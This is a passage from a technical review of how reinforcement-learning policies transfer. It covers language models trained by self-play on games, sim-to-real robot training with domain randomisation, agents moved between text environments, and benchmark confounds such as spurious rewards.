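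With the correction, scores rose on a set of eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two covering science and general knowledge. The average for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model trained only to continue text, rose from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent, which is the paper's headline gain of 10.5 percentage points. A larger version gained 10.1 points. A model already trained to follow instructions gained only 2.0 points, and one already trained to reason gained 1.4, so some of the base models' improvement may come from better use of abilities they already had.

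Training on Kuhn Poker alone raised the smaller Qwen model to 43.4, so the other two games added only about a point. Imitation also accounted for part of the gain. The same model reached 39.7 when trained to copy 25,000 winning games played by a larger model.

To explain the transfer, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 look for three patterns of reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. The frequencies below come from late in training.

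| Pattern | In games | In mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Working through cases one by one | 72% | 71% |
| Calculating expected values | 78% | 28% |
| Recognising a regularity | 35% | 45% |

A poker player might compare folding with calling, and the same habit of separating cases helps with an equation that behaves differently for each whole number. Calculating expected values carried over less, which may be because it matters constantly in poker but in relatively few mathematics problems. The evidence for this account is a correlation between how often the patterns appeared in training and mathematics scores, which rose together. Other training that encourages a model to write longer, more orderly reasoning might have had the same effect.

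Liu and colleagues also compared self-play with training against fixed opponents. A model that trained against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from winning no games to winning 62.5 per cent, but improved less on the reasoning tests than the self-play model did. The self-play model kept winning 51 to 52 per cent of games against a slightly earlier copy of itself, which they take as a sign that the challenge steadily adapted. A win rate near one-half would also fit a model that had stopped improving, so the reasoning tests are better evidence of progress.

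Results on games left out of training need a similar check. In the dice game Pig, the base model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in 0.2 per cent of games, and the model trained on all three games beat it in 99.8 per cent. But models trained only on noughts and crosses or only on negotiation also won about 98 per cent, as did an ordinary instruction-tuned model, so the gap is weak evidence of transfer. The base model was probably failing at something basic, such as stating a legal move. On the three unseen games, the win rate of the model trained on three games was 2 to 9 percentage points higher than that of the instruction-tuned model.

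### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the result

A player can win at poker with a rule of thumb about kings and queens that is useless anywhere else, and SPIRAL rewards that win as much as any other. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, tried to favour reasoning that might transfer. They kept SPIRAL's three games but had GPT-4 score a sample of the model's written reasoning. Their formula is

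new advantage = game advantage × φ + 0.2 × ψ

Here φ runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the reasoning uses general concepts, clear structure and stated principles. ψ runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the reasoning deepens, adapts to the opponent and stays consistent from turn to turn. A win with a game advantage of 0.6 counts as 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8 with the best scores and 0.6 × 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 with the worst, so training discourages the worst-scoring play even when it wins.

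The multiplication causes a problem when ψ is 0, because a loss after fully general reasoning then carries the full penalty, while a loss after reasoning tied to the game carries none. For general reasoning to score higher in games the model loses, the second term has to offset this difference.

The method raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination from 10 to 20 per cent and on the 2025 examination from 3.3 to 13.3 per cent. Each examination has 30 problems, so each gain amounts to three more correct answers. The model's score on a set of programming problems rose by about 10 points. Five human judges rated the trained model's reasoning in 50 games as more abstract and more progressive than that of the comparison models.

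Feng and colleagues also ran SPIRAL with its published code. On AMC-23, another mathematics competition, their SPIRAL model scored 45 per cent, below the untrained model's 50. Liu and colleagues had reported a rise there from 42.4 to 61.6 per cent, averaged over 32 attempts per problem. The gains from self-play on three games may therefore depend heavily on the training set-up or on how researchers measure them. Stratagem's gain also comes partly from GPT-4's judgement of good reasoning, which the games do not supply.

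### How much of the gain is specific to games?

Comparing training on games with similar training without them can separate the effect of the games from that of practice in reasoning. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made such a comparison while adding to SPIRAL's games. GPT-5 wrote the rules and code for new two-player games within three templates, one for each of SPIRAL's games. The templates fixed how rewards and hidden information worked, so the generated code could not change them. In one new game, players compare the remainders left after dividing the sums of their cards by a set number. In another, a player who completes a square of one colour loses.

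Programs then replayed each game to check that it could be played, ended and kept hidden cards hidden. A different language model wrote a second version from the rules alone, and Li and colleagues rejected any game whose two versions gave different results. When they deliberately swapped winners and losers in the code, only this comparison revealed the error. Of 80 proposed games, 26 entered the collection. With SPIRAL's three games and variations, the collection came to 336 versions, about half of which changed only the notation.

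Training had two stages. In the first, called distillation, a small model learned to reproduce the reasoning and moves of a larger model, Qwen3-32B, playing against itself. In the second, the small model trained by self-play. As a control, Li and colleagues distilled Qwen3-32B's correct solutions to logic, spatial and mathematics problems, using the same amount of text. All scores are averages over 13 reasoning benchmarks.

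| Model | Before training | Non-game problems | SPIRAL's games | New games | New games, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

For the smallest model, distilling play from the new games raised the score by 17.0 points, from 45.5 to 62.5. Distilling from the same teacher on non-game problems raised it by 15.3, so the new games added only 1.7 points more, a tenth of their total gain. SPIRAL's games did slightly worse than the non-game problems.

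Self-play then added 2.4 points. The finished model was 64.9 − 60.8 = 4.1 points ahead of the non-game model, about a fifth of the total gain of 19.4. Even this is a generous estimate of what games contributed, because the non-game model had no second stage of reinforcement learning, which might have improved it too. Li and colleagues also selected the self-play result from several checkpoints, which tends to inflate a score, but used the final version of each distilled model. We can be more confident that self-play helped, because the model stayed above its starting point at every checkpoint they tested.

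The finished game-trained models scored higher than the non-game versions with Qwen3-8B (by 5.9 points) and GLM-4 (by 3.6), but 4.9 points lower with Mistral-Nemo. Mistral-Nemo performed slightly worse after training on SPIRAL's games than before.

The difference was larger in mathematics than on average. After distillation, the smallest model scored 45.7 per cent on mathematics with the new games and 40.6 per cent with the non-game problems, although 43 per cent of those problems were competition mathematics. With the games, it scored slightly lower on logic and on spatial tasks. Li and colleagues point out that many of the new games involve calculating scores, which SPIRAL's games hardly do. In a further control, the researchers deleted the teacher's reasoning and kept only its moves, which did not help on their own. The smallest model's average fell to 28.8 per cent, because it had learned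 to answer without working anything out.

Increasing the number of different games from 4 to 23 also raised the average from 59.1 to 63.5, with the number of recorded games held constant. During self-play on SPIRAL's three games, the share of draws rose from between 7 and 13 per cent to between 25 and 31 per cent, depending on the model. With the new games and the researchers' full method, it ended at 14 per cent or less. Draws between evenly matched players provide little information to learn from, so an agent can eventually stop learning from a small set of simple games.

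With more games, the model played each version only rarely, which made SPIRAL's running averages unreliable. Li and colleagues replaced them with a weighted average of two estimates: the mean result of other recent plays of the same game, and a prediction from the game's features, based on results across the whole collection. If recent plays average 0.5, the prediction is 0.1 and the two have equal weight, the resulting baseline is 0.3. On the smallest model, self-play added 2.4 points to the distilled score with the new method, but only 0.2 with SPIRAL's averages.

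Li and colleagues also tested the smallest model on 54 versions of the games that it had not trained on. Against an instruction-tuned model of the same size, it won 39.7 per cent of best-of-three matches after distillation and 42.5 per cent after self-play, so most of its skill at unfamiliar versions came from copying the teacher.

### A model that sets its own problems

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one language model trains without an opponent by alternately inventing short programming problems and solving them. Depending on the problem, it must predict a program's output for a given input, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. Running the code shows whether an answer is right, so nobody has to supply problems or solutions.

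The inventing role receives no reward for a problem the solving role never gets right. Otherwise it receives 1 − p, where p is the fraction of correct attempts. It receives 0.875 for a problem solved in one of eight attempts, and 0.5 for one solved half the time. This reward favours harder problems than the learnability score does.

Two models with 7 billion parameters gained about 11 and 15 points on mathematics tests after practising only on code. Liu and colleagues distinguish this method from SPIRAL because each problem takes a single turn, whereas a game requires a player to respond to an opponent over several. A model that invents problems is not confined to one game's rules, but self-play still limits it to problems that it writes and that a computer can check. Training therefore leaves out any type of problem the model never writes, much as KataGo's training left out the ring of stones.

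## From simulators to physical robots

Unlike the mazes and games discussed so far, the physical world has no designer, so a robot trained in a simulator meets differences that nobody has listed. Its gears have slack, its joints wear, and the light in the room changes. Roboticists call the overall difference between the simulator and the physical world the reality gap. Physical trials are slow and hard on the robot, so some of the results below rest on only ten attempts.

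### Making a simulator unreliable on purpose

In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, Jakobi (1997) proposed a way to cross this gap with a crude simulator. He argued that the simulator needs to be accurate only in the parts that the controller uses. In his method, developers model only a few interactions that are enough for the task, such as how the wheels respond to the motors. They vary everything else so much from one attempt to the next that a controller can succeed reliably only by ignoring it. They also vary the modelled interactions a little, so that the controller tolerates errors in the model.

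He tested this on a wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across. It drove up a T-shaped maze, passed a light on its left or right, and had to turn towards that side at the junction. The simulator used two separate straight corridors instead of a junction. Once the virtual robot had gone some distance along the first, the program moved it to the middle of the second, facing the wall. The wall behind it was solid where a real maze has an opening, so Jakobi set the sensor readings from that stretch of wall arbitrarily, making them high in some attempts and low or random in others.

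An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the better-scoring controllers, took about four hours to produce a small neural network that could do the task. The network turned the real robot the right way in all 60 trials. In 20 of those trials, the corridor was 11 centimetres wide, narrower than the 13 to 23 centimetres used in the simulator.

A second experiment used a camera-guided robot that had to steer towards a white triangle rather than a white square. Earlier controllers, evolved on the real robot, were about 80 per cent reliable and failed when the lighting changed. Jakobi's simulator specified only that a point on either shape looks bright, that a point on the black walls looks darker by an unpredictable amount, and that the floor and ceiling can look like anything. He reports that controllers from this simulator coped with lamps flashing at different rates.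 The earlier controllers had probably come to rely on the usual lighting of the laboratory where they evolved.

Adding noise to a simulator is not enough by itself. *Noise and The Reality Gap*, by Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, describes some controllers that were trained with more noise than a real robot has. Because the extra noise was present in every attempt, they came to depend on it and failed on the real robot. Jakobi therefore insisted on varying the simulator's conditions from one attempt to the next. He thought the hardest part was identifying what to vary, since many features of a simulator arise by accident.

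### Random colours, lights and clutter

In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) applied a similar idea to camera images. They trained a network to estimate the position of a simple shape, such as a cone, on a table. The simulated images did not look realistic. Each had random colours or patterns on every surface, random lights, a slightly displaced camera and up to ten other objects. Because the target's colour changed from image to image, the network could identify it only by its shape and size.

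On 480 real photographs, the networks located their targets with an average error of about 1.5 centimetres, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 in simulation. A robot using them picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. Conventional software planned the arm's movements, so the experiment shows transfer of vision but not of a movement policy.

Tobin and colleagues also removed parts of the randomisation. When they left other objects out of the training images, the average error in cluttered real scenes rose from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres. Colours and lights still varied, but this did not make up for the missing objects.

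### A hand that turns a Rubik's cube

In both studies a person chose how far each property could vary. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) used a program to set these ranges. Their team at OpenAI trained a policy entirely in simulation to handle the cube with a five-fingered robot hand. Existing software computed the solution, and the policy had to carry it out by repeatedly rotating the top face a quarter turn or flipping the cube to bring another face to the top.

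Their method, automatic domain randomisation, sets the range of each property as follows:

1. Training starts with a single simulated hand, based on measurements of the real one.
2. In some attempts, the program fixes one property, such as friction, at the edge of its current range and draws the others at random from theirs.
3. When it has enough results for that edge, it averages them. It moves the edge outwards if the policy did well and inwards if the policy did badly.

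By the end of training, gravity varied between 6 and 14 metres per second squared, and the cube's width between 4.9 and 6.6 centimetres. Like other automatic curricula, the method can vary only the properties that the developers made adjustable.

Akkaya and colleagues measured the breadth of training as

breadth = average over properties of log(upper limit − lower limit)

An increase of 0.69 means a typical range has doubled. Each policy got ten attempts at one fixed scramble on the real hand. A full scramble took 43 steps, and an attempt could continue to 50.

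| Training | Breadth | How the system sensed the faces | Average steps completed | Half scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand, two weeks | at most −0.57 | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, two weeks | −0.08 | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, months (XL) | 0.47 | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic, months (XXL) | 0.48 | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
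| Same XXL policy | 0.48 | Cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The best policy completed the full scramble in two of ten attempts, and never with cameras alone. The scramble was among the hardest, since almost every other position can be solved in fewer quarter turns. The policy may still have been quite dependable at single steps, because a robot that succeeded at each step 96 per cent of the time would finish 43 steps in a row only about one time in six.

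These figures do not isolate the effect of breadth, because the long runs also had far more training. A simpler task, turning a plain block to a series of target positions, gives a fairer comparison. Two policies with the same network, settings and training time differed only in whether their ranges were set by hand or automatically. The policy with hand-set ranges did slightly better in simulation, averaging 42.5 successes out of 50 against 40.5, but the one with automatic ranges did much better on the real hand, averaging 13.3 against 2.7.

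Success on one robot can also be short-lived. A policy from the team's previous project had averaged 18.8 successes with the block, but it averaged 4.0 when they ran it again after modifying the hand and the simulator.

The team then introduced disturbances that training had not included. They put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together, covered the hand with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The policy still managed several turns and flips under each condition, but the team did not count the failures. Some of these disturbances resembled variations in its training. For example, a glove changes the friction and shape of the fingers, and friction had varied throughout training.

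### Did the policy adapt to the hand?

The policy's network had a memory, so it could in principle infer the properties of the hand and cube during an attempt. Chen and colleagues' bounds on the simulator gap rely on this ability, and AdA used its memory similarly to discover hidden rules.

Akkaya and colleagues looked for such adaptation in 10,000 simulated attempts, each of up to 50 flips. The first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average and later ones about 4 seconds. They counted times only from attempts that reached 50 flips, because the average could otherwise have fallen just because attempts with awkward cubes ended early. When they erased the network's memory partway through, the next flip took longer and the times then fell again. When they disabled a random joint, failures rose sharply and then gradually became rarer, though the policy never did as well as with a working hand.

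They also trained a small second network to guess properties of the simulated world from the first network's memory. At the start of an attempt, it did little better than chance at telling whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Within ten seconds it was right more than 80 per cent of the time. For the cube's mass it reached only 50 to 60 per cent, perhaps because mass matters less when turning the faces.

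This is good evidence that the policy adapts to simulated hands. On the real hand, the team noticed that the policy seemed more likely to drop the cube early in an attempt. That would also fit adaptation, but they did not measure it.

### One policy for a thousand bodies

In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*, Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) varied the whole robot. Their program generated 1,012 bodies, about equally split among humanoids, four-legged robots and six-legged robots. The bodies differed in the size of their parts, the number of knees per leg (zero to three) and how far the knees could bend. The researchers set aside a fifth of the bodies for testing. They trained a separate policy for each of the others by reinforcement learning, then trained one network to imitate all of these policies. This network also receives a description of the body it controls, including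 the position and strength of each joint, so it does not have to infer these from the robot's movement.

The average reward on the unseen bodies rose from 18, when the network had learned from 5 per cent of the training bodies, to nearly 30 when it had learned from all of them. When the researchers trained on each type of robot separately, the reward levelled off at about 100 bodies for four-legged and six-legged robots but was still rising at the end for humanoids, probably because humanoids fall over more easily. Recording more practice on the smallest set of bodies soon stopped helping. CoinRun had shown the same pattern, with more levels bringing improvements that more practice on the same levels did not.

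Ai and colleagues then ran the network on two commercial robots without further training. The four-legged Go2 walked steadily on grass, gravel and cobblestones, although all the simulated ground had been flat. When the researchers restricted one of its rear knees, the robot held that leg further back and limped. The humanoid H1 walked on a laboratory floor, but less well. This evidence is descriptive and gives no success rate.

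Neither robot was in the training set, but both resembled robots that were. The generator's basic designs drew on the Go2 and the H1, and the simulated humanoid most like the H1 differed from it by a few centimetres at each joint and about 10 centimetres in height. The test shows transfer to physical robots that were new but similar to those used in training.

### Recent work on handling objects

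*Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) studies vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. It compared how five kinds of randomisation affected real-world success without further training. Varying the camera's position and the table's height helped most, while varying the background or the lighting alone helped only modestly. The best results came from varying everything at once. Changing the background or camera position in every frame raised real-world success by about another 3 to 8 per cent.

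Developers can also combine simulated practice with real examples. *Physical AI* (2026), an overview of the field, describes experiments by Maddukuri and colleagues (2025) on a robot arm and a humanoid. Adding simulated data to real demonstrations improved real-world performance by 38 per cent on average, and it helped even with 400 real demonstrations. The best policies could distinguish simulated images from real ones. This seems to conflict with the idea that a network should treat reality as one more variation, though a policy trained partly on real examples may benefit from treating the two differently.

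### When randomisation goes too far

Jakobi warned that too much variation would prevent any good controller from evolving. Akkaya and colleagues saw a milder effect when they trained new policies on fixed ranges of variation. The policies learned more slowly when the ranges were wider, which is why widening them gradually helped.

Even a policy that finishes training can be too cautious. In an invented example, the delivery robot earns 0.6 points per parcel on both ordinary and very slippery floors if it slows down for corners. If it takes them at full speed, it earns 0.8 on an ordinary floor and nothing on a very slippery one. When 10 per cent of the training floors are slippery, full speed averages 0.72 and is the better choice. If the developers widen the range until 40 per cent are slippery, full speed averages only 0.48, so the robot learns to slow down at every corner, even in a dry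 office. A policy with memory could avoid much of this loss by testing its grip before choosing a speed.

A 2026 study of humanoid walking, *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, measured how far a robot strayed from its commanded forward speed. The typical error was 0.35 metres per second with narrow randomisation ranges, 0.20 with intermediate ones and 0.27 with wide ones. The width of the ranges had little effect on sideways speed or turning. In *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025), more randomisation made a racing policy more robust but limited its performance.

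The usual advice is to measure what can be measured and randomise the rest. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends this for tasks that need speed or precision, and adds that training on implausible combinations of properties can make a policy ignore the wrong things. Another option is to keep training after deployment. *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) does this under safety constraints, so that a policy trained with properties randomised over wide ranges can adjust to the robot it controls.

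Theory gives little help in choosing the ranges. According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), the known bounds on the simulator gap all assume a finite set of actions, but most robots' motor commands vary continuously.

### New physics and new tasks

These robots met many unexpected conditions, but almost always while doing the task they had practised. This is easier than facing a new task, because a policy can often correct for an effect without identifying its cause. The policy for the Rubik's cube received new readings about 12 times a second, so it could adjust the hand's grip when the cube slipped, whether the cause was a worn fingertip or a glove. Causes that the simulator left out also tend to produce familiar effects that randomisation covers, such as less friction or a slower response.

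A robot cannot infer a new goal from the way a cube slips in its hand. Akkaya and colleagues trained separate policies for the block and the Rubik's cube, even though both tasks used the same hand. Tobin and colleagues had to train a new network to find a tin of Spam. The network could then pick out the tin from groceries that were absent from its training, and the robot picked up the tin in 9 of 10 attempts.

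Most of these policies cannot be given a different kind of task. The walking network accepts only a speed and a direction, and the hand's network accepts only a target position for the cube and its faces. A vision-language-action model can at least receive an unfamiliar request in words. However, *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* randomised the table, camera, lighting and clutter around a task, which tests whether a robot can do a familiar task in different surroundings.

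## Language models trained in one environment and tested in another

Programmers can describe a shop, a kitchen or a puzzle in text, so researchers can train a language model to act in one such environment and test it in others with different rules, goals and commands.

The usual experiment starts with a model pretrained on a large body of text. Researchers record its score in every environment, train a copy by reinforcement learning in environment A alone, and test that copy in environment B. The cross-environment transfer from A to B is the copy's score in B minus the original model's score in B. Repeating this for every pair of environments gives a grid of gains and losses.

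Most of the studies below train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, often eight, and the algorithm compares the attempts with one another:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If two of eight attempts succeed and earn 1 point each, a success has an advantage of about 1.7 and a failure about −0.6. The algorithm then makes the text of the successes more likely and the text of the failures less likely.

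### Large gains at home, small ones elsewhere

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, used five text environments. In WebShop, the model searches and clicks to find a product that matches a request. In SearchQA, it answers questions using a search engine. In TextCraft it crafts Minecraft items, in ALFWorld it does household chores, and in BabyAI it moves around a grid. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and averaged the scores from eight attempts at each test task. The table gives the change in score, in points out of 100.

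| Trained in | 3B, same environment | 3B, other four | 7B, same environment | 7B, other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the 3B model gained 51 points in the environment it was trained in and 3.3 points in others. The 7B model gained 41 and 3.4 points, respectively.

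Training in BabyAI produced the worst average. The 7B model's WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3, while its total over the other three environments rose slightly, so the average was negative only because of WebShop. BabyAI lists the available actions at every turn, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on the list and could not choose valid actions without it. That may be part of the explanation, but the 3B model trained with the same lists, and its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4.

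The largest gain in an unfamiliar environment was 18.5 points, for the 7B model trained in SearchQA and tested in WebShop. Both environments involve searching. In one example, the untrained model pasted the whole request into the shop's search bar and got irrelevant products, while the trained model searched for the key details and found the right item.

Other gains are harder to connect with a particular skill. Training in each of the other four environments raised the 7B model's BabyAI score by between 6 and 13 points, although shopping has little in common with moving around a grid. Perhaps the model learned something that helps in any text environment, such as giving one clear command per turn.

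The test environment seems to have mattered at least as much as the training environment. Scores in TextCraft and BabyAI rose in all 16 tests of models trained elsewhere, while scores in ALFWorld and SearchQA rose in only 6 of 16. Xi and colleagues attribute the difference partly to feedback. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" after every invalid command, so a model new to it gets no hint about its mistake. The smallest differences are weak evidence, however, because BabyAI's test has only 90 tasks and TextCraft's has 100.

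### Easy tasks first, then one environment after another

Xi and colleagues also divided the tasks in each environment into easy and hard ones, by how well the untrained 7B model did on them. Transfer between the two groups was strong. Training the 7B model only on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

Training on easy tasks before hard ones usually worked best, though not by much. With the 3B model, this order beat the reverse order in all five environments. It also beat a random mixture in four of them, by 0.8 to 2.7 points, but did 3.3 points worse in SearchQA. With the 7B model, it beat the mixture in three environments.

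The researchers then trained the 7B model in two environments, one after the other, for all 20 ordered pairs. The second round of training never lowered the score in the first environment by more than 10 points, and usually lowered it by much less. A model trained in WebShop and then TextCraft scored 86.3 in WebShop and 82.5 in TextCraft, compared with 86.5 and 80.9 for models trained in only one of them. The main exception was the model trained in ALFWorld and then BabyAI, which scored only 75.6 in BabyAI, compared with 88.8 for a model trained only there.

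The order of training also affected scores in environments not used in either round. Training in BabyAI and then SearchQA gave scores 15.6 points higher in TextCraft and 10 points higher in ALFWorld than the reverse order. Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI is an easier start because it gives detailed feedback. But the same order gave a score 10.7 points lower in WebShop.

Finally, they compared training in all five environments in turn with training on a shuffled mixture of them. The results were similar, and the order made little difference to the final scores. Because these models had practised in every environment, the comparison shows how well a model retains several known skills but can't measure transfer to a new environment.

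### Does a more realistic environment transfer better?

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, training in one environment usually improved performance somewhat in the others. In the Meta study *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that it mostly lowered performance. They used WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and SciWorld, a simulated laboratory for experiments. Before training, their model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so it would have had little ability to lose there.

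They therefore prepared two starting versions. One had 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop. The other learned by imitation from expert demonstrations in SciWorld and from the model's own attempts in ALFWorld and WebShop. The researchers then trained each version by reinforcement learning in one environment at a time, repeating every run three times. The table gives success rates for the version that began with imitation.

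| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | | 13.0% |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | |

All 12 scores in unfamiliar environments fell after the training, so "better transfer" here means a smaller drop. The results may differ from those of Xi and colleagues partly because this model had already been trained in three of the four environments. It may therefore already have gained whatever a first round of training in any text environment provides.

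Household chores resemble laboratory work more than pushing boxes around a grid does, so one might expect ALFWorld to prepare a model best for SciWorld. The Sokoban model did better there, at 13.0 per cent against 10.0. Liu and colleagues conclude that realism is not what matters most and propose two other properties:

- State information richness is the amount of information that the agent has to process at each turn. They measure it by the average length of an observation, which was about 3,100 characters in Sokoban and 1,600 in ALFWorld.
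- Planning complexity is the difficulty of putting together a long plan. They measure it by the average number of steps in an attempt, counting every failure as the maximum of 50. The average was 44 in Sokoban and 34 in WebShop.

SciWorld and Sokoban, which preserved performance elsewhere best, scored fairly high on both measures. WebShop had long observations but short plans, and ALFWorld had short observations. This evidence is weak because the four environments differ in many ways, and the researchers looked for properties that fitted the ranking after they had seen it. Some of the differences are also small, with ALFWorld averaging 42 steps and SciWorld 43.5. Liu and colleagues call the evidence indicative, not conclusive.

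They also considered whether the Sokoban model forgot less simply because it had learned less. Its success rate in Sokoban had risen by 36 points, while the ALFWorld model's success rate in ALFWorld had risen by 61. They therefore trained in Sokoban for twice as long, until the gain reached 68 points. The model still kept more of its ability in WebShop than the ALFWorld model did. But its success rate in SciWorld was now 9.7 per cent, about the same as the ALFWorld model's 10.0, so the original comparison between the two models may have depended on when training stopped.

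### Adding irrelevant detail

Liu and colleagues obtained stronger evidence by changing only the observations and keeping the goals, actions and rewards the same. In half of the training attempts, they added text unrelated to the goal. An agent that had to slice an apple, for example, might also read that the wall was blue. Tobin and colleagues similarly used random colours and clutter to train a robot's vision.

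Across both starting versions, the added text raised 11 of 15 scores in unfamiliar environments, lowered three and left one unchanged. When the version that began with imitation was trained in WebShop, it scored 25.8 per cent in ALFWorld with the added text and 17.0 per cent without it. When it was trained in Sokoban, the added text made no difference to its score in SciWorld. Only that ALFWorld score was higher than before the training, so the added text mostly reduced the drop in scores that training caused.

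Because the researchers chose what text to add, this experiment can show that the text caused the improvement. It does not test planning complexity, which is difficult to change without changing the task. It also does not establish that any long observation would help, because irrelevant sentences train a model to ignore text, while a long product description may contain details needed for the task.

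### Written reasoning and earlier training

The models in these experiments normally write out their reasoning before each action. When Liu and colleagues switched this off, scores in the training environment sometimes improved, but scores elsewhere usually fell. After training in ALFWorld, the version whose training began with imitation succeeded in 30.5 per cent of WebShop tasks with written reasoning and 1.0 per cent without it. The exceptions were mainly in Sokoban, where some models did better without written reasoning.

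Liu and colleagues think a model that writes out its reasoning is less likely to learn shortcuts that work in only one environment. Their comparison cannot fully separate this effect from the benefit of reasoning during the test, because they switched reasoning off in both training and testing. The comparison also lacks a baseline score for the starting model without reasoning.

Prior imitation training protected the skills it covered. After Sokoban training, WebShop success fell from 34.4 to 15.0 per cent without prior imitation, but only from 38.3 to 34.0 per cent with it. The imitation data did not include Sokoban, where the effect was the opposite. After WebShop training, Sokoban success changed from 12.5 to 12.8 per cent without prior imitation, but fell from 14.1 to 9.0 per cent with it. Preparing a model for the environments its developers expect may therefore make it more fragile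 in environments they did not anticipate.

### From mathematics to law and medicine

Reinforcement learning on sets of questions shows a similar pattern. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 openly available models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. Across 16 benchmarks, the trained models averaged 2.9 points higher in the subjects they had trained on and 3.2 points lower in other subjects. Outside their training subjects, 12 models did worse and six did better, with changes ranging from −28 to +24 points.

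These models differed in many ways besides the subject they were trained on, so Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model, using the same settings and 40,000 problems for each. One copy was trained on mathematics, one on programming and one on knowledge-based subjects. The mathematics copy improved at programming, but both it and the programming copy got worse at the knowledge-based tests, which include law, finance and medicine. Hu and colleagues attribute this pattern to the exact, step-by-step reasoning that mathematics and programming share.

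The remaining copy improved at mathematics but got worse at the knowledge-based tests, even though it had practised on that kind of question. Hu and colleagues suggest that knowledge-based subjects have too little in common for practice in one to help with another.

Training in one subject does not always lower performance in others. A Llama model trained on mathematics instead gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 in the other subjects. Larger models did not transfer better in these comparisons. As size increased, gains grew more in the training subjects than in the others.

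Some of the scores are too low to measure knowledge. PubMedQA is a set of medical questions whose answers are yes, no or maybe, so even random guesses should often be right. One model scored 3.3 per cent before its training in finance and 1.3 per cent afterwards. It probably didn't give its answers in the format that the checking program required.

### Did the model already have the skill?

Answer formats can produce apparent transfer as well as apparent failure. Suppose a model can solve 60 per cent of the problems in each of two environments, but half the time puts its answer where the checker cannot find it. It scores 30 per cent in both. Training in one environment teaches it to put the answer in the right place, and its score rises to 60 per cent in both. The measured transfer to the second environment is 30 percentage points, although the model is no better at solving problems.

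Subtracting the untrained model's score does not remove this confound, because the model may have acquired skills from its pretraining text that the score does not reflect. Training may then raise the score by bringing out those skills rather than by teaching new ones.

Experiments with random rewards showed how large this effect can be. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when it was trained with correct rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic rewards, reports that Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

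The starting scores were probably too low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen's standard chat format substantially reduced the untrained model's accuracy. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained to reason should at least beat the untrained model when the untrained model is shown a few worked examples, which takes almost no effort. A follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, describes an irrelevant prompt that raised the same Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 per cent over its default prompt, without any training.

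Researchers disagree about why random rewards work. One explanation is that the training activates answers the model has already memorised. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 per cent of MATH-500 problems when given part of their text, compared with 3.8 per cent for a Llama model. In the same paper, only correct rewards gave stable gains on a benchmark the Qwen model could not have seen. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues for this explanation.

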